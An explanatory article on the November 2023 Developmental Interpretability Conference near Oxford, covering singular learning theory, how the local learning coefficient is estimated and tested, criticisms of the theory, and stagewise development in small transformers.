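# The Developmental Interpretability Conference in Oxford, November 2023

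## The meeting, its organisers, speakers and recordings

The Developmental Interpretability Conference was a week-long research meeting that began on 5 November 2023 at Wytham Abbey, a historic house near Oxford. It covered how structure forms inside neural networks during training, mainly using singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that Sumio Watanabe had been developing for about 25 years. Jesse Hoogland, Stan van Wingerden and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who had announced a new AI safety research group called Timaeus two weeks earlier, organised it with Daniel Murfet, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne. They hoped the mathematics would let researchers see when and how a network acquires a capability or disposition, and so help with AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend.

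### Networks, landscapes and degeneracy

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training starts with random values and repeatedly adjusts them slightly to lower the network's error on a batch of examples. Nobody writes the procedure that the trained network follows, and it is hard to infer from the parameters. Interpretability is the attempt to work out this procedure. Its best-known branch, mechanistic interpretability, usually starts from a fully trained network and looks for features (internal signals that stand for something in the input) and circuits (groups of parameters that carry out one piece of the computation).

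Developmental interpretability studies how structure forms in a neural network during training, rather than only examining the finished network. It is modelled on developmental biology, where researchers explain a body by following its growth from the embryo. In *Probing the Developmental Landscape of Neural Networks*, Hoogland (2024) compares an untrained network to a "pluripotent" stem cell, able to become many things, which passes a series of milestones on its way to a "differentiated" final form. These milestones are geometric, in a sense that depends on the idea of a loss landscape.

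The loss landscape is the surface that gives the model's error at every setting of its parameters. If there are only two parameters, they can be pictured as the coordinates on a map, with the error as the height of the ground and training as a walk downhill. Much of classical statistics assumes that the surface near the best setting is shaped like a bowl, with one lowest point.

Many different parameter settings can work equally well in a neural network. Consider a toy network that multiplies its input by one parameter and then by a second. If the right answer is to multiply by six, then 2 and 3 work perfectly, as do 1 and 6 and every other pair with the same product. These pairs form a curve along which the error stays at its minimum. If the right answer is always zero, either parameter can be zero while the other takes any value, so the perfect settings form two straight lines that cross.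 The error changes unusually slowly around the crossing. A small step away from it in any direction raises the error less than a step of the same size at right angles to one of the lines further out.

Degeneracy is this freedom to move in some directions with little or no change in loss. The crossing point is a singularity, where the set of perfect settings has no smooth shape, and the theory is named after such points. In *Embryology of AI*, a later interview on The Cognitive Revolution, Hoogland and Murfet described the landscapes of real networks as jagged surfaces full of singularities.

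Singular learning theory is Watanabe's theory of Bayesian learning for models, such as neural networks, in which different parameter settings can give the same behaviour. A Bayesian learner spreads probability over all the settings and updates this distribution, called the posterior, as data come in. In a textbook model, the posterior concentrates around the best setting. In a singular model, a region's probability depends on how many of its settings are nearly perfect as well as on how good its best setting is, so a highly degenerate region, which has more of them, collects more probability. Watanabe measures this degeneracy with the learning coefficient, which tracks a model's effective complexity. With little data, a simple region that fits roughly can hold most of the probability. As data accumulate, the penalty for a rough fit grows until the posterior undergoes a phase transition in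 the strict sense, jumping to a more complex region that fits better.

The theory also bears on the old puzzle of why large networks do well on new data. They often have enough parameters to fit their training data perfectly, which should lead them to memorise rather than learn. The organisers of *Machine learning, singularity theory and phase transitions* (2023), a University of Amsterdam workshop that preceded the Oxford meeting, gave Watanabe's answer, which is that a model's performance on new data depends on its effective dimension rather than its number of parameters.

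All of this concerns an ideal Bayesian learner, though. Ordinary training adjusts a single set of parameter values to reduce the loss and keeps no posterior. The organisers' research plan depended on how far Watanabe's results carry over to ordinary training.

### The research plan of July 2023

*Towards Developmental Interpretability* (Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel et al., 2023) set out that plan four months before the meeting. The four organisers wrote it and posted it on 12 July on LessWrong, a forum where much AI safety research first appears. Their working hypothesis was that enough of a network's knowledge and computation, though not all, emerges in phase transitions for these to be the organising principle of interpretability.

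"Towards Developmental Interpretability" gives three reasons for studying phase transitions. First, other researchers had already reported sudden changes in training. One of its two main examples is work by Olsson and colleagues on induction heads, circuits in language models that spot a repeated pattern in a text and continue it. Second, transitions should be easy to find, since in physics measurable quantities change violently at a transition. Third, the hope was that different networks would pass through similar transitions. The comparison is with biology, which could not exist as a science if the organs of each mouse, though every mouse is unique, did not fit together in the same way.

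The bolder part of the plan was the conjecture that most of what deep learning researchers loosely call phase transitions in training are phase transitions in Watanabe's sense. The authors acknowledged that the two are different kinds of thing, since a training run resembles the path of a single particle, and physicists do not speak of a phase transition in a single particle. They expected a link because the geometry of the loss landscape is a common cause of both. This makes the conjecture plausible, but a sudden change in training could still have no Bayesian counterpart, and vice versa. At that point they had checked the details by hand in one toy model, a small network that has to store more features than it has dimensions.

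If the conjecture held, safety researchers could at least detect when a structural change happens during training, trace it to a subset of the parameters and relate it to existing structures. Evaluators would then know when and where to look. Ideally, they could intervene before a network forms a dangerous capability such as deceptiveness, or abort the training run. The most ambitious hope came from logic, where in one simple model of computation a program can also serve as a complete record of how it was built from basic parts. Hoogland and colleagues hoped to treat the history of a network's phase transitions as a similar record, and so recover something like the network's underlying program.

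They were frank about how it might all fail, and gave four ways:

- Transitions could be too infrequent, with a few large structures forming suddenly and nearly everything else forming gradually.
- They could be too frequent, so that watching for them simplifies nothing.
- They could be too large, each involving most of the network, which would leave researchers to reinterpret the whole model every time.
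- They could be too isolated, with no way to combine the separate structures into an account of the finished model.

They responded to the worry about size with evidence that learning is fairly local. For example, networks can perform very well even when researchers confine training to a tiny subspace of the parameters.

The worry about frequency came up again in October, in the comments under *Announcing Timaeus*. One reader suspected that a transition detector would go off constantly. Someone from the research side replied that transitions probably vary in size and that the big ones are the easiest to see, so the small ones would not overwhelm anyone. That seems right, but they also conceded that the transitions that matter for alignment might all be small, and that finding them might take a great deal of computing power or much more sophisticated ideas.

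Readers criticised the July post on several grounds. The alignment researcher John Wentworth thought it had understated its case. He argued that a network changes slowly between transitions, so an observer can extrapolate and has plenty of warning, whereas extrapolation breaks down at a transition, so safety work most needs to catch those moments. His argument depends on transitions being fast, but Timaeus reported in February 2024 that some of the transitions it had found were not fast when measured in training steps, which makes the argument much weaker for those transitions.

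Another reader, Mikhail Samin, asked whether anyone could see a transition coming. Murfet answered that performance on training and test data lags behind the underlying change, and that in limited experience the learning coefficient had moved earlier. He did not know whether it moved early enough to catch a structure as it starts to form, which matters a lot for the hope of aborting a training run in time.

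In a later review of the post, Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, called the agenda one of the most interesting in the field, largely because its authors try to understand deep learning directly and combine theory with experiment. Her main reservation was about emphasis. She would have centred the agenda on the possibility that singular learning theory explains why networks generalise to new data, which it might do whether or not phase transitions turn out to be common. She also said the field lacks a version of the theory that replaces ideal Bayesian inference, which is computationally intractable, with the kind of training engineers actually use, and an account of what distinguishes real network architectures from arbitrary singular models. The authors had tried to bridge the first gap with their conjecture.

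Naomi Saphra had already urged interpretability researchers to study saved copies of a network from different points in training, and Hoogland agreed in the comments that her proposal was close to his. He wrote that the difference was his emphasis on phase transitions as Watanabe's theory describes them.

The timetable gave six months to sanity checks, in which the group would assemble a library of known transitions and analyse each with its existing tools. It would then build new tools. The Oxford meeting therefore fell in the middle of the test, before the outcome was known.

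### From Berkeley to Oxford

The Oxford conference was the fourth gathering on these ideas in five months. The first was a two-week summit on singular learning theory and alignment, which began in Berkeley on 19 June 2023. In *Singularities against the Singularity*, the organisers planned to hold the first week online and the second in person. Lin (2023), in *Singular Learning Theory and Alignment Summit 2023*, described tutorials live-streamed from the Topos Institute, followed by research talks. Watanabe gave the keynote. The July research plan came directly out of this summit and already promised a follow-up in November.

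Van Wingerden, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues (2023) invited applications to that follow-up on 25 August in a short post, *Apply for the 2023 Developmental Interpretability Conference!* Two smaller events took place between the call and the conference. From 18 to 21 September, the University of Amsterdam hosted an informal workshop on a new paper about estimating the learning coefficient. The first day was for background lectures, since the audience had mixed training. In early October, the group ran a two-day hackathon in Melbourne with two local organisations, AI Safety Melbourne and Responsible AI Development.

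Van Wingerden, Hoogland and Gietelink Oldenziel (2023) publicly announced Timaeus in *Announcing Timaeus* on 22 October, almost two months after the call went out, though they had been planning it since June. Hoogland, the executive director, had a master's degree in theoretical physics from Amsterdam and had co-founded a health-technology company before moving into AI safety. Van Wingerden, who had the same degree and had been chief technology officer of an algorithmic trading firm, ran operations and finances. Gietelink Oldenziel, a doctoral student at University College London with a background in mathematics, handled strategy and outreach.

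Murfet, whose field was the mathematics at the centre of the Oxford meeting, had a less clear position in Timaeus. The Effective Altruism Forum version of the announcement lists him in the core team as research director, while the LessWrong version introduces him as the mathematician who established the research agenda to which Timaeus was contributing. By February 2024 Timaeus was describing his Melbourne research group as a close collaborator.

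The new organisation was small, with a grant of $142,000 through Manifund, a charitable funding platform, and was hiring its first research assistants. Its founders acknowledged that a better theory of deep learning could also speed up the development of more capable AI, as could drawing more scientists into the field. They said they were seeking advice on this, and added in the comments that they decided project by project whether to publish.

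### The week at Wytham Abbey

Van Wingerden and colleagues scheduled the conference for 5 to 12 November. Attendance was free, and Wytham Abbey provided lodging, food and transport between the house and Oxford. Participants paid for their own travel to Oxford, but the organisers invited anyone who couldn't attend because of the cost to say so in their application. The places filled up, and a later note at the top of the call said that latecomers could follow some of the talks online, or possibly come for a day if they were already in the area.

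The conference drew on algebraic geometry, Bayesian statistics and physics, and the organisers did not expect anyone to have mastered all three. As preparation, they strongly recommended Liam Carroll's *Distilling Singular Learning Theory*, a series of introductory posts, and suggested several lectures from the Berkeley summit, which participants did not need to have attended.

Participants also did not have to accept the case for AI risk. The organisers said that superintelligent AI would pose a serious risk to humanity and that their agenda was meant to reduce it. But they thought the science was of broad interest, and they invited sceptics to contribute on their own terms. This fits with what they wrote about Timaeus in October, when they said that AI safety had too few senior researchers and that singular learning theory could help established mathematicians and physicists enter the field.

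According to the call, the programme would include a refresher on the basics of singular learning theory and developmental interpretability, followed by the latest advances. The group had two research papers more or less complete by then. One, by Lau and colleagues, gave a method for estimating the learning coefficient, and the other, by Chen and colleagues, analysed phase transitions in the toy model mentioned above. The results on small language models did not come out until the new year. So participants probably saw the theory, the new estimation method and the toy model results, but no evidence from anything like a practical language model.

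In its February 2024 progress report, Timaeus described the event as a seven-day conference that had brought in academics from Spain, the Netherlands, Australia and Japan. A two-day programme followed, in which the group introduced senior researchers to long-term open problems in one subfield of its agenda. In the same report, Timaeus still named senior researchers able to set directions and lead projects as its current bottleneck. A year after the conference, Hoogland still counted such events as part of the group's outreach strategy. In the AXRP podcast episode *38.2* (2024), he listed the developmental interpretability workshop between the Berkeley summit and ILIAD, a later and broader conference that also covered other theoretical approaches to alignment.

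The progress report links to recordings of the Oxford talks but gives neither speakers nor titles.

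## The learning coefficient and how it is estimated

The learning coefficient, written λ, measures how fast the set of nearly perfect parameter settings shrinks as the tolerance for error falls. Researchers can track this single number during training, and Watanabe's theorems relate it to the solutions a Bayesian learner prefers. The research programme behind the Oxford meeting therefore depends heavily on whether researchers can measure λ in a real network, and on what the measurement means.

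### Complexity as volume

Around a setting at the bottom of a valley in the loss landscape, the nearby settings whose loss is higher by less than a small amount ε form a region. Watanabe proved that as ε approaches zero, the volume of this region shrinks in proportion to ε^λ, sometimes multiplied by a power of log(1/ε).

Suppose there is one parameter, w, and the loss is w². The loss stays below ε as long as w lies between −√ε and √ε, an interval of length 2ε^(1/2), so λ is 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, the interval has length 2ε^(1/4), so λ is 1/4. The second loss is much flatter near its minimum. Dividing ε by 10,000 makes the first interval 100 times shorter, but the second only 10 times shorter.

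| Loss | Size of the region with loss below ε | λ | Half the number of parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| w² | 2ε^(1/2) | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| w⁴ | 2ε^(1/4) | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| w₁² + w₂² | πε (a disc) | 1 | 1 |
| w₁²w₂⁴ | proportional to ε^(1/4) | 1/4 | 1 |
| (w₁w₂)² | roughly proportional to ε^(1/2) · log(1/ε) | 1/2 | 1 |

The last row describes the earlier two-parameter toy network when the right answer is always zero. The logarithm comes from the crossing point. If the right answer is always six, λ is still 1/2 but the logarithm disappears.

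When a valley is bowl-shaped in every direction, λ is half the number of parameters, which is why counting parameters works in classical statistics. In a singular model, λ can be far smaller. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) estimated it at around 1,000 for a digit classifier with about 1.9 million parameters, where half the parameter count would be over 900,000. The paper also interprets λ as roughly the number of extra bits needed to halve an error that is already small.

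Watanabe's original learning coefficient describes the whole parameter space. The local learning coefficient (LLC) applies the same definition to the neighbourhood of one parameter setting, so researchers can use it to study a particular network. Both coefficients depend on the data as well as the architecture, so the same network can have a different λ on a different task.

### The free energy formula

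Free energy is the negative logarithm of the probability that a Bayesian learner gives to the data within a region of parameters, and the learner prefers the region where it is lowest. Watanabe's formula for it, leaving out smaller terms, is

F ≈ nL + λ log n

where n is the number of data points and L is the loss at the best setting in the region. The first term penalises a poor fit and the second penalises complexity. Because n grows much faster than log n, the balance tips from simple regions to accurate ones as data accumulate.

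For example, suppose a simple region has a loss of 0.11 and a λ of 5, while a complex region has a loss of 0.10 and a λ of 20. With 1,000 data points, the complex region has an advantage of 10 units from its better fit but a penalty of about 104 for its extra complexity, so the learner favors the simple region. With 100,000 points, the advantage is 1,000 and the penalty is about 173, so the learner favors the complex region. The switch happens at roughly 14,400 points.

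In the second term, λ measures how much of the remaining region each improvement in accuracy rules out. It does not measure the overall size of a valley, which contributes only a constant that does not grow with n.

Watanabe also made his claim about effective dimension precise by proving that a Bayesian learner's expected error on new data exceeds the best achievable error by about λ/n. In a classical model, λ is half the parameter count.

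### Estimating it in a trained network

Calculating the learning coefficient exactly requires resolution of singularities, a hard technique from algebraic geometry that is infeasible for most networks. Edmund Lau, Daniel Murfet and Susan Wei released a practical estimator in August 2023. It perturbs the parameters of a trained network and measures how much the loss rises. An expanded version of their paper, with more co-authors, appeared in 2025 at AISTATS, a machine learning and statistics conference.

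1. Take a trained network and record its parameters, w*, and its loss.
2. Define a probability distribution over nearby settings, proportional to exp(−nβL(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²). The first part favours low loss. The second is a restraining term, with strength γ, that favours settings close to w*. The factor β, equal to 1/log n, softens the preference for low loss so that the samples spread out.
3. Draw samples using stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). Each step moves the parameters slightly downhill on a small batch of data, pulls them slightly back towards w*, and adds random noise.
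4. Throw away the early steps and average the loss over the rest.
5. Subtract the loss at w* and multiply by n/log n.

This method gives the correct values in the one-parameter cases. If the loss is w² and the restraining term is negligible, the average loss over the distribution is 1/(2nβ), and multiplying by nβ gives 1/2. The same calculation for w⁴ gives 1/4. The method is also sensitive to small changes in loss. With a million data points, the scaling factor n/log n is about 72,000, so an average rise in loss of 0.01 gives an estimate of about 720.

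Watanabe had proved that an estimator of this kind gives the right answer as the amount of data grows, but his proof does not cover two changes that Lau and colleagues made. First, they replaced a hard boundary around w* with the restraining term. They conjecture that the answer stays the same for suitable values of γ, and leave the proof to future work. Second, they used small batches, which makes sampling computationally feasible but removes the formal guarantee that the samples follow the intended distribution.

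If the sampler's steps are too small or too few, it does not explore the whole neighbourhood and the estimate comes out low. Lau and colleagues advise running the chain until the loss is flat, since even a slow upward drift can mean a serious underestimate. In their main tests they discarded the first 90% of each chain. If the steps are too large, the estimate comes out high or the numbers overflow.

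A different problem arises when the starting point is not a minimum. The sampler can move to an area with lower loss and return a negative complexity, which makes no sense. A stronger restraining term helps prevent this, but one that is too strong obscures the shape of the landscape that the method is supposed to measure. The problem is particularly relevant to developmental interpretability because a network in the middle of training is usually not at a minimum.

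### Tests against known answers

When the Oxford conference took place, there was little evidence that the estimator was accurate. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (Furman and Lau, 2024) reports that the August 2023 work had recovered known values only in toy models with two parameters. For models of around two million parameters, it had shown that repeated runs agreed with one another, which does not establish that the estimates were correct.

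Furman and Lau turned to deep linear networks, which multiply their input by a series of matrices with no nonlinear step in between. Such a network can only compute what a single matrix could, but its loss landscape is highly degenerate, and the mathematician Miki Aoyagi had recently worked out its exact learning coefficient, λ. Her formula also shows that parameter counts can be very misleading, because λ tends to fall in randomly generated networks as the number of layers rises, even though the number of parameters goes up.

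The researchers tested 545 random networks, from about a thousand parameters to 100 million, and the estimates tracked the theoretical values across the whole range. The largest size had only 54 runs, partly because computing power was limited and partly because some sampling chains diverged. The estimates remained accurate when the researchers first had to find a minimum by ordinary training. In a small nonlinear network, where no exact value was available, SGLD agreed almost exactly with a slower sampler that uses the full dataset at every step.

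This was a big improvement, but Furman and Lau acknowledged a flaw in the comparison. Aoyagi's formula gives the smallest coefficient among all the perfect settings, while they measured the coefficient at a random one. They expected the two values to be close but did not know whether they were.

In *From Global to Local*, Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) constructed settings where they could compute the exact local learning coefficient, and used them to compare five samplers for estimating it. The networks had up to 100 million parameters in the most degenerate settings and up to about 10,000 in more typical ones, where the exact calculation is harder. Every sampler was accurate on average at some step size, but at the step sizes where plain SGLD was accurate, a significant fraction of its runs diverged.

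A variant called RMSProp-SGLD, which adapts the step size to each parameter, performed best. It was accurate over a wider range of step sizes, and it failed obviously when the step size was badly wrong. Plain SGLD could return a plausible but inaccurate number without warning, as Hitchcock and Hoogland also found when they measured single attention heads in a small language model.

The errors in this benchmark varied with degeneracy. Plain SGLD gave values that were too low at the most degenerate settings and accurate elsewhere, while RMSProp-SGLD gave values that were too high at the typical settings. Many studies use only changes in the estimate. A constant error would affect them little, but degeneracy is supposed to change during training, so part of an apparent change could come from the sampler. RMSProp-SGLD was also among the best at ranking networks in the correct order, which is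 somewhat reassuring.

Nobody has a full explanation of why the method works as well as it does. Existing proofs that SGLD converges assume limits on how steeply the loss can rise, and Hitchcock and Hoogland prove that deep linear networks with more than one layer violate these limits. They also warn that these networks do not show every kind of degeneracy. For nonlinear networks, few exact values are known. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) gives upper bounds at some singular points, which match previously known values when the network has a single input. Researchers can use these bounds to identify some estimates as too high, but not to confirm that an estimate below the bound is correct.

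When the true value is unknown, researchers have to check whether the estimates behave sensibly. Lau and colleagues trained ResNet18, a standard image classifier, with different learning rates, batch sizes and momentum. Most runs reached almost zero training loss, but the settings that gave better accuracy on new images also gave lower LLC estimates. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research for AI safety, uses this ability to distinguish models with similar losses as its example of what the LLC can do. The result fits the theory well, but it is a correlation across training settings and does not show that a low LLC caused the better accuracy.

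### Single attention heads and larger models

A single learning coefficient for a whole network gives little information about which part has changed. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, introduced a version that can be restricted to one component, one kind of data, or both. Researchers restrict it to a component by varying only that component's parameters, and to a kind of data by measuring the loss on that data instead of the original training mix.

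Wang and colleagues applied this to attention heads in two-layer language models. Attention heads are the components that move information between positions in a text. Their values started out similar and diverged during training. By the end, heads with low values were running simple algorithms, such as matching brackets or continuing a repeated pattern. Heads with high values had memorised many short word sequences, including ones with gaps, which the researchers call multigrams. Because the coefficient separates heads by what they do, this is better evidence than the ResNet result that it reflects something about internal structure. Hoogland discussed a previously unknown multigram circuit that the group had found this way in an interview with Filan (2024), *Jesse Hoogland on Singular Learning Theory*.

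By 2026 researchers had applied the LLC and related methods well beyond toy models. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) cites applications to language models of up to 6.9 billion parameters and to a reward model (a network that scores another model's outputs) of 9 billion. It also identifies three gaps in that work. Researchers had no independently identified mechanism to check the results against, and no standard for how far the sampler may move the parameters. They also had not separated the estimate from Fisher information, an older and simpler measure of how much each parameter matters.

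The last gap seems the most serious for the theory. The argument for the LLC is that it captures degeneracy that simpler measures miss, so if Fisher information gave the same results in large models, there would be little practical reason to prefer the LLC.

A related method measures susceptibilities, which describe how a component of a model responds to a small change in the data. In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) used susceptibilities to group pieces of text in models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. Nearly all the groups corresponded to recognisable patterns, but the method found fewer groups in the larger models than in one with 14 million parameters. The researchers hope to close this gap with better data and analysis.

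### Does the theory explain generalisation?

On 19 November 2023, a week after the Oxford meeting ended, Joar Skalse posted *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*. Skalse had attended the June summit in Berkeley and had earlier worked on generalisation, the ability of a trained model to do well on new data. He accepted Watanabe's theorems but denied that they explain why neural networks generalise.

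Skalse argued that a function with low λ need not be simple. Bayesian learners favour low λ, and functions that are simple in the ordinary sense tend to generalise, but the theory does not connect low λ with that kind of simplicity. To show this, he described a learning machine with 15 parameters that produces polynomials, arranged so that a complicated polynomial has more redundant directions around it than a simple one. The machine satisfies the theory's assumptions, yet it is biased towards the complicated polynomial. He concluded that the mapping from parameters to functions and the learner's prior are what matter, and that singular learning theory abstracts away from both.

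Commenters made him correct details of the example, but Murfet agreed that such machines exist. Lau and colleagues later included a neater example in their paper, partly in response to Skalse. Their model has one parameter and computes w⁸f₁ + (1 − w⁸)f₂, where f₁ is a simple function and f₂ is a random lookup table. Near w = 0, where the model computes the lookup table, the squared error behaves like w¹⁶, so λ is only 1/16. Near w = 1, where it computes the simple function, λ is 1/2. The lower λ therefore favours the lookup table. Lau and colleagues conclude that λ measures how hard a function is for a particular model to implement, rather than the function's inherent complexity.

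Replying in the comments under Skalse's post, Murfet distinguished two questions. The first is how a model with far more parameters than it seems to need can generalise at all. He thought the theory came close to answering this, provided that its results carry over from infinite data to realistic amounts and from Bayesian learning to ordinary training. The second is why neural networks in particular generalise on the kind of data people care about. Murfet said the theory was far from answering that, and Skalse replied that this was exactly his criticism.

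Murfet also conceded that some introductory writing had encouraged a stronger reading, and said he had met people at Berkeley who believed the theory had solved the harder question. FAR.AI's summary of Hoogland's talk, *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, gives this stronger reading, stating without qualification that the theory explains why neural networks generalise. In *A comment by Patrick Foré, professor from University of Amsterdam*, Foré suggested listing what people want from the theory beside what it currently provides. He also thought Skalse's own explanation, a strong bias in how parameters map to functions, could count as part of the study of singular models.

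Hoogland defended a link between λ and simplicity in real networks. He argued that the redundancies in Skalse's polynomial machine are the same at every parameter setting, whereas many of those in a neural network appear only at particular settings. For example, if a network's graph is made of straight segments and two neighbouring segments line up, the joint between them can slide along without changing the graph. The parameters therefore have an extra way to vary when the graph is simpler. Skalse agreed that low λ probably goes with simplicity in neural networks, but objected that this is an additional fact about networks, which the theory's theorems do not establish. His objection seems right, and the lookup-table example makes it hard to deny.

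Another objection is that the theory relies on infinite data. Skalse argued that classical learning theory already explains good performance when data are unlimited, so the interesting cases are those with limited data. Vaintrob argued in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* that, with so many parameters, the theory's approximation could be wildly wrong for any realistic amount of data. Murfet regarded this as an empirical question. He said the free energy formula had worked surprisingly well with small datasets in a toy model, but left open whether it would for large language models.

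Skalse and Murfet ended up with similar views on what the theory might be good for. Murfet said it was valuable at that point for understanding phase transitions and emerging structure rather than for explaining generalisation. Skalse had already written that it was a good candidate for studying sudden changes in training.

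## Phase transitions and stages in training

Developmental interpretability started from the idea that structure in a network forms in phase transitions. The term covers two different events. Singular learning theory exactly defines the first, a switch in the solution an ideal Bayesian learner favours as it sees more data. The second is a sudden change during ordinary training, usually seen as a drop in the loss. Much of the research since the Oxford meeting bears on how closely the two are related.

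### When a Bayesian learner switches

Suppose region 1 of the parameter space is simple but fits the data roughly, while region 2 is more complex but fits better. Then L₁ is greater than L₂, and λ₂ is greater than λ₁. By the free energy formula, the two regions have free energies of about nL₁ + λ₁ log n and nL₂ + λ₂ log n. The learner favours whichever is lower, so region 2 wins once

n(L₁ − L₂) > (λ₂ − λ₁) log n

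The switch happens when n/log n reaches (λ₂ − λ₁)/(L₁ − L₂). If the loss gap L₁ − L₂ is 0.01 and the complexity gap λ₂ − λ₁ is 2, this ratio is 200 and the switch happens near n = 1,460.

The switch is fairly abrupt because probability depends exponentially on free energy. In this example, the simple region is about 45 times as probable as the complex one at 1,000 data points. At 2,000 points, the complex region is about 120 times as probable as the simple one.

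If region 2 were both more accurate and simpler, the learner would favour it at every n and there would be no switch. The calculation leaves out smaller terms, including the effect of the learner's prior. These can delay or prevent a switch, especially when n is small.

### Why a sudden drop in the loss is a different event

Gradient descent moves a single parameter setting in small steps, often on a dataset of fixed size n, so the loss can drop suddenly without any change in n. A Bayesian switch may also have no counterpart in training. A Bayesian learner can shift its probability between two distant regions of parameter space, but gradient descent has to travel from one to the other, and the loss may be high in between.

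Sudden drops in the loss can have mundane causes. Suppose the toy network that multiplies its input by two parameters has to learn to multiply by six. If both parameters start near zero, progress is slow at first because the gradient for each parameter is proportional to the size of the other. Progress speeds up as both grow and levels off near the solution, which produces an S-shaped loss curve.

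A reader of the October 2023 Timaeus announcement complained that people often say "phase transition" when all they have observed is a curve like this. The reader suspected that the formation of induction heads, a popular example in the field, was just several components needing one another. One of the researchers replied that nobody had yet established Bayesian phase transitions in networks beyond toy models, but that there was a way to look for them. If the learning coefficient rises while the loss falls, a Bayesian switch between the same two regions probably exists at some sample size. This test is reasonable but weak, because it shows that the two free energies cross somewhere without showing whether that has anything to do with why the network changed.

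Later work on the relation between the two kinds of learning is mixed. *Almost Bayesian* (Hennick and De Baerdemacker, 2025) models late training as diffusion through a porous material and finds that, with reasonable settings, gradient descent settles locally into a softened version of the Bayesian posterior, adjusted for which places it can reach. That adjustment matters a lot because the Bayesian account ignores reachability. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) says that real training probably does not sample from the posterior.

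*Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) illustrates the difficulty. Its Bayesian theory of how copy heads emerge agrees with networks trained in the ordinary way, but only because the researchers filtered out training runs that got stuck at poor minima. A Bayesian learner cannot get stuck like this. Vanessa Kosoy had suggested closing this gap by extending the theory to a practical sampling algorithm, perhaps with some geometric quantity that determines how long the sampler takes to converge.

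### Polygons in a toy model

*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023), which appeared a month before the Oxford meeting, compared the two kinds of transition in a network small enough to analyse by hand. The network takes six numbers, only one of which is nonzero at a time, compresses them to two and is trained to reconstruct the original six. Each input has two weights, which can be drawn as an arrow in a plane. The network has to fit six arrows into the plane with as little interference as possible.

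Chen and colleagues proved that certain regular polygons are critical points, where the loss surface is level and gradient descent stalls. In a pentagon, the network represents five inputs as evenly spaced arrows of equal length and ignores the sixth, while in a hexagon it represents all six. There are 18 known families of these critical points, including many variants of the square.

The pentagon has a loss of 0.0687 and a λ of 7, while the hexagon has a loss of 0.0482 and a λ of 8.5. The λ values differ because, in the pentagon, the ignored input's two weights and its bias (a constant added to the output) can all vary without changing the loss. The hexagon fixes these three parameters, and each adds a half to λ.

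The two main terms of the free energy alone would put the switch from pentagon to hexagon near 445 data points. When Chen and colleagues also estimated the effect of the prior, which favours small weights, the prediction moved to 601. In their samples from the posterior, the switch appeared between 600 and 700. The agreement is impressive because the formula is only guaranteed to hold as the number of data points goes to infinity. They cautioned against reading much into the results below 400 points.

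They then trained the same network with stochastic gradient descent. The loss settled on plateaus that matched the catalogued critical points. Whenever it dropped from one plateau to the next, the estimated LLC jumped, a pattern they called "opposing staircases". They conjectured that the transitions seen in training correspond to Bayesian transitions between the same regions, which is known as the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis.

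The hypothesis does not imply that every transition in the posterior also occurs in training. Chen and colleagues never saw the switch from pentagon to hexagon in training, although it was the one they had confirmed in the posterior. They wrote that there is no necessary relation between the two kinds of transition.

The hypothesis is also easier to satisfy than it sounds, because any swap in the ranking of two regions counts, even if a third holds nearly all the probability. For example, some training runs moved from the pentagon to a variant with slightly lower loss and a λ of 8.5. By the published values, the two swap ranks at around 1,600 data points, so the move has a Bayesian antecedent, even though the hexagon is overwhelmingly more probable than either by then.

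Liam Carroll and Edmund Lau published an account of these results on 8 November 2023, in the middle of the conference week. They expected both kinds of learning to proceed through phase transitions more generally, though they did not expect polygons in other networks. They wrote that it was an open question how far the antecedent hypothesis applied beyond the toy model.

### Stages in small transformers

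The first serious attempt to answer this question came out in February 2024 and was later published in a journal as *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2025). Hoogland, Wang and colleagues studied two transformers, the type of network behind modern language models. One was a language model with about 3 million parameters. The other had about 50,000 and did linear regression "in context", meaning it was given a series of inputs and outputs produced by a hidden linear rule and had to predict the next output.

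They saved copies of each network during training and estimated the LLC of every copy. They then smoothed the resulting curve and used its plateaus, where the LLC briefly stopped rising or falling, as the boundaries between stages. They searched for matching changes in behaviour and internal structure only after setting these boundaries.

| Stage | Training steps | Change in loss | Change in LLC | What the researchers found |
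|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language 1 | 0–900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | Predicts each word fragment from the one before |
| Language 2 | 900–6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | Learns common longer sequences and uses position |
| Language 3 | 6,500–8,500 | −0.18 | −1.57 | Heads that attend to the previous fragment form |
| Language 4 | 8,500–17,000 | −0.40 | +8.62 | Induction heads form and complete the circuit |
| Language 5 | 17,000–50,000 | −0.34 | +1.77 | No significant change found |
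| Regression 1 | 0–1,000 | −0.32 | +21.4 | Predicts roughly zero, ignoring the examples |
| Regression 2 | 1,000–40,000 | −2.21 | +149 | Learns to use the examples |
| Regression 3 | 40,000–126,000 | −0.07 | −12.3 | Gets worse on unusually large inputs; many weights fall to zero |
| Regression 4 | 126,000–320,000 | −0.05 | −44.1 | The same collapse spreads to earlier layers |
| Regression 5 | 320,000–500,000 | −0.029 | +3.56 | No significant change found |

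The method is attractive mainly because it needs no prior knowledge of what the network is learning. In the regression model, standard measures of curvature did not show the clear boundaries that the LLC did. Similar stages appeared when the researchers repeated training from different random starts.

On the other hand, matching changes are easier to find when the search comes after the boundaries are drawn. Hoogland and colleagues call the evidence suggestive and say that a causal link between degeneracy and structure remains to be established. The reader's S-curve explanation also fits the language model fairly well, since the later heads depend on the earlier ones. It would explain why the abilities arrive in that order, but not, by itself, why the LLC should mark the boundaries.

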